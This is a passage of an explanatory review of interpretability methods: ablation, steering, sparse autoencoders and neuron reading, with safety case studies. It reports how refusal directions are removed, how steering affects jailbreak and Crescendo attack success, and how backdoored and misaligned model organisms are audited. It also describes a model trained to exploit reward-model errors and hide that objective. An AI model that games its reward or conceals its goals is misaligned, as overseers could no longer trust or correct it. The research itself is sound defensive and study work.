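Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, so that no later layer could write it back.

For an SAE latent with activation f and direction v, researchers subtract the latent's contribution:

x′ = x − f v

Clamping the latent to a value c generalises the subtraction: x′ = x + (c − f) v, where c = 0 gives the subtraction itself. Both formulas keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, they also lose that part and may mistake the resulting damage for an effect of the latent.

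Steering adds a fixed amount of a direction d:

x′ = x + α d

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the concept. If a harmful request has a reading of 0.6, steering with α = −1 lowers the reading to −0.4, whereas ablation sets it to 0.

In the two-neuron example, ablating the harmful direction (0.8, 0.6) also affects harmless medical text. At strength 1, this text has activations (−0.28, 0.96) and a harmful reading of 0.352. Ablation subtracts 0.352 × (0.8, 0.6), leaving about (−0.56, 0.75). The harmful reading drops to 0, but the medical reading also falls, from 1 to 0.876, because the two directions overlap. If later layers use the medical reading, the model may answer a harmless medical question slightly worse.

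Subtracting the SAE latent avoids this side effect because, with a threshold of 0.5, the harmful latent is inactive on the medical text and there is nothing to subtract. But a harmful request of strength 0.4 is also below the threshold, so subtraction leaves its signal unchanged. The same happens under absorption, where the general harm latent is inactive on a request for a poison recipe. Subtracting that latent wouldn't change the model's answer, and a researcher might conclude that the harm feature is unnecessary even though the test never removed it.

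### Controls

Any large change to the activations can alter what a model writes. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. If the random directions reduce refusals just as much, the original result is little evidence that the chosen direction has a specific effect on refusals.

With SAEs, a better control is another latent that is about as active as the candidate, because removing a latent that is almost never active would change little, whatever it represented. Steering with a matched but unrelated latent also helps show whether any damage comes from the concept or from steering in general.

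The prompts should be new, as in the search for candidates. Researchers also need to test the model's general abilities and check that its answers still make sense. If they only counted sycophantic answers, a model that repeats one word forever would look like a success.

### When the results mislead

Removing a feature may have no effect because another feature produces the same behaviour, as in the earlier example with two refusal latents. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours rely on several redundant pathways, which makes strict necessity hard to show. A null result is evidence that the model can produce the behaviour without the feature, but the model may still use it. Removing several candidate features together is a better test.

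A positive result can mislead when steering pushes activations outside their normal range. Suppose a neuron in a later layer makes the model add a health warning, and its output is ReLU(m − 2), where m is the medical reading. A harmful request of strength 1 raises m by 0.352, so the neuron outputs 0. Steering along the harmful direction with α = 10 raises m by 3.52, so the neuron outputs 1.52. The model then adds a health warning, which an ordinary harmful request would never make it do. The very high values in Templeton and colleagues' clamping experiments carry the same risk.

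Trying a range of strengths, including ones that occur in ordinary text, reduces this risk. Another option is to take the feature's value from one real input and insert it into another:

recovery = (score after the swap − score before it) / (score on the source input − score before the swap)

For example, suppose a model refuses a harmless request with a probability of 0.1 and a harmful one with a probability of 0.9. If replacing the feature's value on the harmless request with its value on the harmful one raises the probability of refusal to 0.7, the recovery is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The inserted value occurs on a real request, but it may never occur in combination with the rest of the harmless text.

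Even a well-controlled positive result doesn't explain how the model normally produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that steering can change several features at once, or work through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

### Sycophancy and refusal in three Qwen models

A model might help with harmful requests because it is too eager to please the user. If so, making it less sycophantic should also make it refuse more of them. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and measured sycophancy and refusal separately.

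The researchers prepared 1,750 queries for each model, 250 in each of seven domains: bad plans, requests for emotional validation, false premises, faulty reasoning, questionable actions, biased judgements and harmful requests. Each model answered every query twice, once with instructions to be sycophantic and once with instructions to be independent. The researchers used the pairs of answers to 1,400 queries to find a feature and kept the other 350 queries for testing.

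To find the feature, they ran both answers through an existing SAE and scored each latent on each answer by averaging its five highest activations. They chose the latent whose score increased most, on average, from the other answer to the sycophantic one. In 47.7% of pairs for the 2B model and 78.0% for the 35B model, the chosen latent was among the 50 with the largest score differences.

The first test was steering. In the 2B model, adding the latent's direction at strength 3 turned 128 of 146 independent answers (87.7%) sycophantic. Subtracting it at the same strength turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers (57.4%) independent. Repetitive or unclear answers did not count as successes. The effect was weaker in the 9B model, though adding the direction still changed more than half of the independent answers.

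The researchers then looked for a change that would last after the steering stopped. They adapted a technique from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, applying the direction only during fine-tuning. Suppose the training answers require a sycophancy reading of 3. If the researchers supply 2, the model's weights need to supply only 1, which is what remains after fine-tuning. If they supply −2 instead, the weights have to supply 5. Adding a sycophancy direction during training should therefore leave a less sycophantic model.

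The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, with and without the added direction, then tested the models on 400 new prompts. As predicted, adding the direction at modest strengths reduced sycophancy. The 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of the 400 prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, but to only 131 when the direction was added at strength 5. Negative strengths made all three models more sycophantic.

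As a control, they repeated the training with three random SAE latents per model and compared positive with negative strengths of 1, 2 and 5. For the chosen latent, the average gap in sycophancy was 36.8 percentage points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B and 41.0 in the 35B. The largest gaps in the expected direction for a random latent were 1.2, 0.8 and 15.0. At higher strengths, random latents in the 35B model could reduce sycophancy as much as the chosen one, so only the results at low strengths are good evidence about the chosen latent.

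Adding the direction reduced sycophancy but did little to increase refusal. The researchers gave the fine-tuned models 296 clearly harmful requests and counted any usable help as compliance, even if it came with a warning. In the 2B model, adding the direction at strength 5 reduced sycophancy by 43.0 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals also fell, by 7.1 points. In the 35B model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points, while refusals rose by only 1.7 points. In the 9B model, at a higher strength, refusals fell slightly. Making the models more sycophantic did not consistently weaken refusal, and some random directions raised refusals as much as the chosen one or more.

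This is stronger evidence against a simple link because one of the seven domains used to choose the latent consisted of harmful requests. In those pairs, the sycophantic answer was meant to comply and the independent one to refuse, so the selection should have favoured a latent that affects both sycophancy and refusal.

The researchers then added a short appeal to each of the 296 requests. Each appeal urged the model to answer directly and also praised it, asked for its trust, claimed to depend on it or expressed disappointment. For this test, they used stronger training additions of 10 for the 2B model, 80 for the 9B and 30 for the 35B.

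| Model | Training | Refused without the appeal | Refused with the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None (base model) | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Fine-tuning with the direction added | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | None (base model) | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Fine-tuning with the direction added | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | None (base model) | 88.9% | 91.9% |
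| 35B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Fine-tuning with the direction added | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Training on sycophantic answers made all three models give in to the appeal more often. Adding the direction during training recovered more than half of the lost refusals in the 9B model and 95% in the 35B, and raised the 2B model's refusal rate above its starting level. Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing sycophancy doesn't guarantee more refusals of plain harmful requests, but can help a model keep refusing under pressure.

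The second conclusion is less certain. The strengths were well above the range in which the chosen latent clearly outperformed random ones, so the recovery may not depend on sycophancy in particular. The appeal is also an odd measure of pressure, since all three base models refused more often with it, perhaps because being told not to refuse makes a request look suspicious. The 2B model's refusals of plain requests fell at strength 5 but rose by 34 points at strength 10, although sycophancy was lower at both strengths. A developer who suppresses a sycophancy feature therefore needs to measure refusal directly, at the strength they intend to use.

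### Strengthening refusal with an SAE latent

Steering a refusal feature increases refusals, but it can also impair the model's other capabilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already undergone extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

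The candidates were latents active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal to one prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 latents met this criterion. With candidates clamped to 12, the model was tested on 250 questions from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks. Several latents increased refusals, and latent 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

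The table compares two settings of this latent with an instruction telling the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal figures are for WildGuard, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
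| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The latent is close to sufficient for refusal but not specific to it. Applying the specificity formula to the four columns gives a score of 0.36 at a setting of 10 and 0.21 at 12, compared with 0.45 for the safety instruction. Steering at the higher setting also reduced the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, from 56% to 33%. The safety instruction reduced it to 29% with almost no loss of ability.

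O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the ability tests, so the losses on MMLU and GSM8K came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other. As a comparison, they clamped a latent for Western philosophy, which could reduce the scores even more and led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping latents this way rather than from refusal itself. A refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off.

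Steering had much smaller side effects at low settings. Clamping latent 22373 and a second refusal latent to 4 reduced the success rate of one type of automated jailbreak from 54% to 13%, while the MMLU score fell by only 3 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. However, the researchers had generated those jailbreaks against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier finds a prompt suspicious, which would leave most harmless conversations unaffected.

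### AxBench

Results for one latent in one model don't show how SAEs generally compare with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

For steering, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

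score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. This penalises the kind of steering that makes a model repeat one word. The researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. They also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text. These are averages over the four layers:

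| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

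Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than every method that changed its activations, and far better than all of them except ReFT-r1. As in earlier comparisons, the linear probe detected concepts well but steered badly, here even worse than the SAE latents. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

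Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to their labels, which often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that researchers had picked the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to what the model reads, while others mainly affect what it writes, and few do both. For example, steering strongly with a latent that was active on "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Steering with a latent that promoted "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

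To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues amplified each latent while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checked whether the words the logit lens associated with it became more likely. Keeping only latents that did well on this test raised the steering score on Gemma-2-9B to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their own scores without the filter were already 0.293 and 0.387, so much of the gain came from other differences in procedure. The filtered scores also exclude concepts whose latents failed the test, whereas the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts.

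*From Input to Output* (2026) compares filters across every share of concepts kept. Its own filter uses a language model to judge each latent's likely inputs and effects. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, this filter scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the test by Arad and colleagues, which therefore did slightly worse than no filter.

Other work also shows that the choice of latent matters a great deal. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that a different selection rule raised the average score for SAEs on Qwen-2.5-3B from 0.171 to 0.399. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering, and that adding latents split from the same concept can help.

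The best SAE results come from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange forums. They matched latents to the tags those latents predicted best, such as "baseball", and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts, so the tags were probably easier. Dropping the test for effects on the output made only a modest difference, which suggests that a latent with an accurate label often influences the topic it detects. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful to researchers checking a latent's label than to companies controlling a model in use.

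## Reading single neurons directly

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers can often read single neurons directly instead of using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated concepts to be studied one at a time, but these groups think weak tools and unfair comparisons produced much of that apparent mixing. Researchers who read neurons directly wouldn't need to train an SAE. They would also avoid some of the faults described earlier, because neurons are part of the model itself, so they leave no reconstruction error and don't depend on the random seed of a second network.

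### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together account for one behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural.

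For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They estimated how much each component contributed to the choice of verb and kept the components with the highest estimates. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs, using two measures:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything removed) / (normal score − score with everything removed)

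completeness = (score with only the circuit removed − score with everything removed) / (normal score − score with everything removed)

The score measures how strongly the model favours the right verb over the wrong one. Removing a component means fixing it at its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the score is normally 4 and falls to 0 when every component is removed. If it is 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit removed, the faithfulness is 0.95 and the completeness is 0.05.

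About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits of SAE latents needed about as many components, although those circuits could also include the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than latents. One of the two reasons Arora and colleagues give is that those studies used the entries of the MLP block's output vector. These entries aren't neurons in the sense used here, because the vector is an update to the residual stream, where no axis is special. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, so some of the SAEs' reputation came from a poor baseline.

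The other reason was the attribution method. Most circuit studies use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs a single backward pass and treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. For example, SiLU multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. RelP holds this factor at its value on the current input, so a flat stretch in the curve no longer makes a neuron's contribution look like zero.

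In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, for example by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer. Other researchers had found similar steps with cross-layer transcoders, which need a lot of training.

Both tasks are simpler than any behaviour a safety team would want to explain. The choice between "does" and "do" depends on whether one noun is singular or plural, and the sentences follow templates. The results also held when the researchers computed the attributions without matched pairs, which is encouraging for behaviours that are hard to put into pairs. But these results don't show that refusal or deception in a long conversation depends on so few neurons.

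### What a neuron adds

Most earlier work labelled neurons by the texts that made them fire. But each neuron also has a fixed output vector, so researchers can also study what it adds to the residual stream when it fires. This output may have one clear meaning even when the texts that activate the neuron seem unrelated.

Gated MLP blocks complicate this slightly. In many of them, a neuron's activation is

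a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are two lists of input weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about 2.86 × −2 = −5.7, so the neuron subtracts a large multiple of its output vector. If g · x is −3 instead, the first factor is only −0.14 and the neuron adds almost nothing. A neuron can therefore push the stream in two opposite directions. Researchers call its positive and negative activations its two poles and often study them separately.

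*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron's negative pole makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

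Shone (Anthropic Fellows Program) and Dunlap (Anthropic) read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which lists the words a direction makes more likely. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. An output vector can mix unrelated concepts. If it were the sum of directions for "John" and "asbestos", the neuron would promote both words every time it fired. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

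They also looked at two other common objections to studying neurons. One is that the same direction might mean different things in different layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons across layers. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other is that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that this was true, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

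The John neuron shows how much this approach can explain, but also a limit for safety work. A developer who wants to detect questions about password cracking can't rely on this neuron, because it also fires on questions about the Gospel. Knowing that both lead to "John" doesn't help tell them apart. By the definition that Barez and colleagues use, the neuron probably still counts as polysemantic, since it responds to two distinct concepts and affects what the model writes about both. The finding of 1% or fewer concerns what neurons add, so many neurons could still be poor detectors.

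### Goodfire's audits

The boldest claims come from Goodfire, a startup that studies why AI models behave as they do. In his October essay, Goodfire researcher Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the architecture, which made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

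He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition had caused the mixing, we would expect smaller networks to pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons responded to broader categories. For example, smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks divided those cars among several neurons. This is the best evidence in the essay against superposition as the cause of the mixing in this network. It doesn't rule out superposition in language models, which have far more concepts to represent.

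From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90% of those poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, an automated project that he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much clearer the neurons themselves have become.

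He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends to neighbouring concepts, and then to neighbours of those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined two unrelated things.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) reports measurements to accompany the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, which raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their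 activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The team then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado", which may be because both words end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

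AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

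A description can pass a comparison with random text even if it is much too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about cracking passwords, and its description is "computer security". Few random passages are about computer security, so the description would separate them almost perfectly from the passages that activate the neuron. But a developer who relied on it would wrongly expect the neuron to fire on advice about installing updates. The simulation test is more convincing because it uses the description to predict activations token by token and measures the effect on the model.

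### Neurons in safety tasks

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as safety tools in open-weight models. Neurons come with the model, whereas probes need labelled examples and SAEs need a dictionary. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words the J-lens gave for their outputs.

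The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, a linear probe did better than SAEs once researchers had labels. Neurons may be most useful for detecting a new kind of misuse before anyone has collected examples of it.

Shone and Dunlap steered the model by adding a neuron's output vector to the activations, which changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. SAE latents did less well in AxBench, although the two studies used different tests. Part of the reason may be that Shone and Dunlap took the output into account from the start when choosing neurons. Arad and colleagues had found that latents steer better when researchers choose them by their effect on the output.

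They also compared fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron. A crosscoder has to learn which latents two models share, but neuron 2760 in layer 28 is the same unit before and after fine-tuning, so the comparison needs no extra training. The test cases were model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and some of the methods worked from the models' weights. Working from weights could be an advantage over the search for the toxic persona latent, which relied on prompts already known to trigger the behaviour.

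Fine-tuning mostly seemed to reuse functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. This fits the earlier evidence that training on bad advice strengthens characters a model already represents. It also suggests why neurons can be informative here, since what is known about a neuron's meaning in the original model still largely applies after fine-tuning. As with the other tools, though, success on model organisms may not extend to behaviours that arise in ordinary training and leave fainter traces.

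Another case study examined unlearning, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap studied public models to which other researchers had applied unlearning, targeting material related to WMDP-cyber, a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and in some cases the mechanism resembled a backdoor. This difference is important to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, because someone else might recover knowledge that is only hidden.

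Other researchers look for "safety neurons", the neurons a model needs in order to refuse harmful requests. They mask a set of candidates by setting their activations to zero, then compare the result with masking the same number of random neurons. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. If masking 500 candidates lowers this to 40% and masking 500 random neurons lowers it only to 88%, the candidates clearly matter more for refusal than an average set.

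But an average set of random neurons is a weak control. Tigges and colleagues found that most activations on any given token hardly matter, so masking random neurons will usually do little. As with SAE latents, a fairer control would use neurons that are just as active on the same requests but seem unrelated to safety.

### What counts as one concept

Cammarata says his estimate of 90% depends on what one counts as a single thing, how far one looks into weak activations and which layers one examines. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

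Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had looked for a property shared by cats and cars that would explain why one neuron responds to both, and found none. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the neuron detects a single feature, but its activation still doesn't show whether the image contains a cat or a car.

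The same could happen with a neuron that matters for safety. It might first detect requests for poison, then extend to toxic chemicals, toxicology, and finally ordinary hospital notes. Each step makes sense, and someone who watched the neuron develop would understand it well. But it would end up responding to both harmful requests and medical text, which is the problem the two-neuron example began with. Recursive generalisation would make such a neuron easier to explain but no better as a detector.

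There is also a risk of finding connections after the fact, because most pairs of concepts have something in common and a researcher who expects a link will often find one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this kind of risk to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods, including probes, SAEs and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative. Tigges and colleagues took a step in this direction by making predictions on new text, where a connection invented to fit two old examples would often fail.

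By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations of the image classifier AlexNet than did principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's argument about outdated architectures may apply to it too. Gong and colleagues reported at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 that some of the mixed structure recurs across different language models.

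### Weak activations

Tigges and colleagues could discard 92.2% of the activations because the loss hardly rose. But the loss is an average over all text, so it can hide large changes in rare behaviours. If the loss is normally 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. Every token might have become slightly harder to predict, or the loss might have risen by 5.8 on just 1% of tokens, which would make the model about 330 times less likely to predict each of those tokens correctly. If those tokens were the first words of refusals, the model could be much worse at refusing even though the average loss hardly rose.

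Weak activations can also add up. If a thousand neurons each add 0.005 along the refusal direction, they contribute 5 in total, more than a single strongly active neuron that adds 3. An investigator who studied only strong activations would find the single neuron and miss most of the signal. This is why a probe can succeed where no individual neuron does. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

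He also argues that a neuron's weak activations are usually related to the concept it mainly responds to. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and some of its apparently unrelated activations come just before the word "boat". But related text can cause the most trouble for a monitor, because harmless discussions of a dangerous subject are common and look similar to harmful ones.

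An outside group has checked how far the result on sparsity extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up in every family of dense models, meaning those without experts:

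| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the choice between two forms of a verb, while this test required preserving the model's predictions in general. The difference matters to an investigator who doesn't know which behaviour to look for, because a person can read 200 neurons but not 286,000 for every token, even if each has a perfect label.

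The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Besides its routed experts, the Qwen model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%. That is still sparse, and sparser than in any of the Gemma 3 models.

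Some of the apparent clarity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting the text beforehand can therefore make a neuron seem more specialised than it is. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

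### How other researchers responded

The essay drew a lot of praise, but several well-known researchers were unconvinced. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that the field can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

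The disagreement is partly about what is new. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers have been describing neurons that match recognisable concepts since at least 2012, so few people doubted that some neurons are readable. The new claim is that nearly all neurons are readable. Even if that is true, a list of labelled neurons doesn't explain how a model comes to deceive someone. Circuits are meant to provide that explanation, but the worked examples so far concern grammar and simple facts.

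The texts used to test neurons may also have made them look clearer than they are. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability should help people anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and therefore recommends tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells people more about the model's behaviour than they would learn by reading the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues held NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs to a similar standard, and none improved the predictions.

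Goodfire sells tools for understanding models, so it benefits commercially if people believe that models are easy to understand. The Information reports in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was trying to understand the security breaches its AI had caused. He was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to the same outlet's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

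This is a reason to look for outside confirmation, and there is some. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford, published their results before the essay appeared. Shone and Dunlap reached similar conclusions about what neurons add, though Anthropic, which hosted their work, is also one of Goodfire's backers. The models are open, so anyone can repeat the measurements. The estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main function has had less scrutiny than the result on sparsity, and inneratom-ai plan to test it next with a labelling study.

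## Results on audited and deployed models

Researchers know which flaw they planted in a model organism, so they can score the conclusions of investigators who weren't told. Nobody knows for certain which flaws an ordinary model has, so an investigator who finds none may have missed one.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known planted flaw comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training in place of human judges. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model organism, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, the model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to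 recipes with chocolate, and others dangerous, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

One model added chocolate to an omelette recipe because it believed reward models would score the recipe higher. An investigator might easily notice the chocolate, but to succeed they had to find out why it was there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people tried this without knowing the objective, and three found it.

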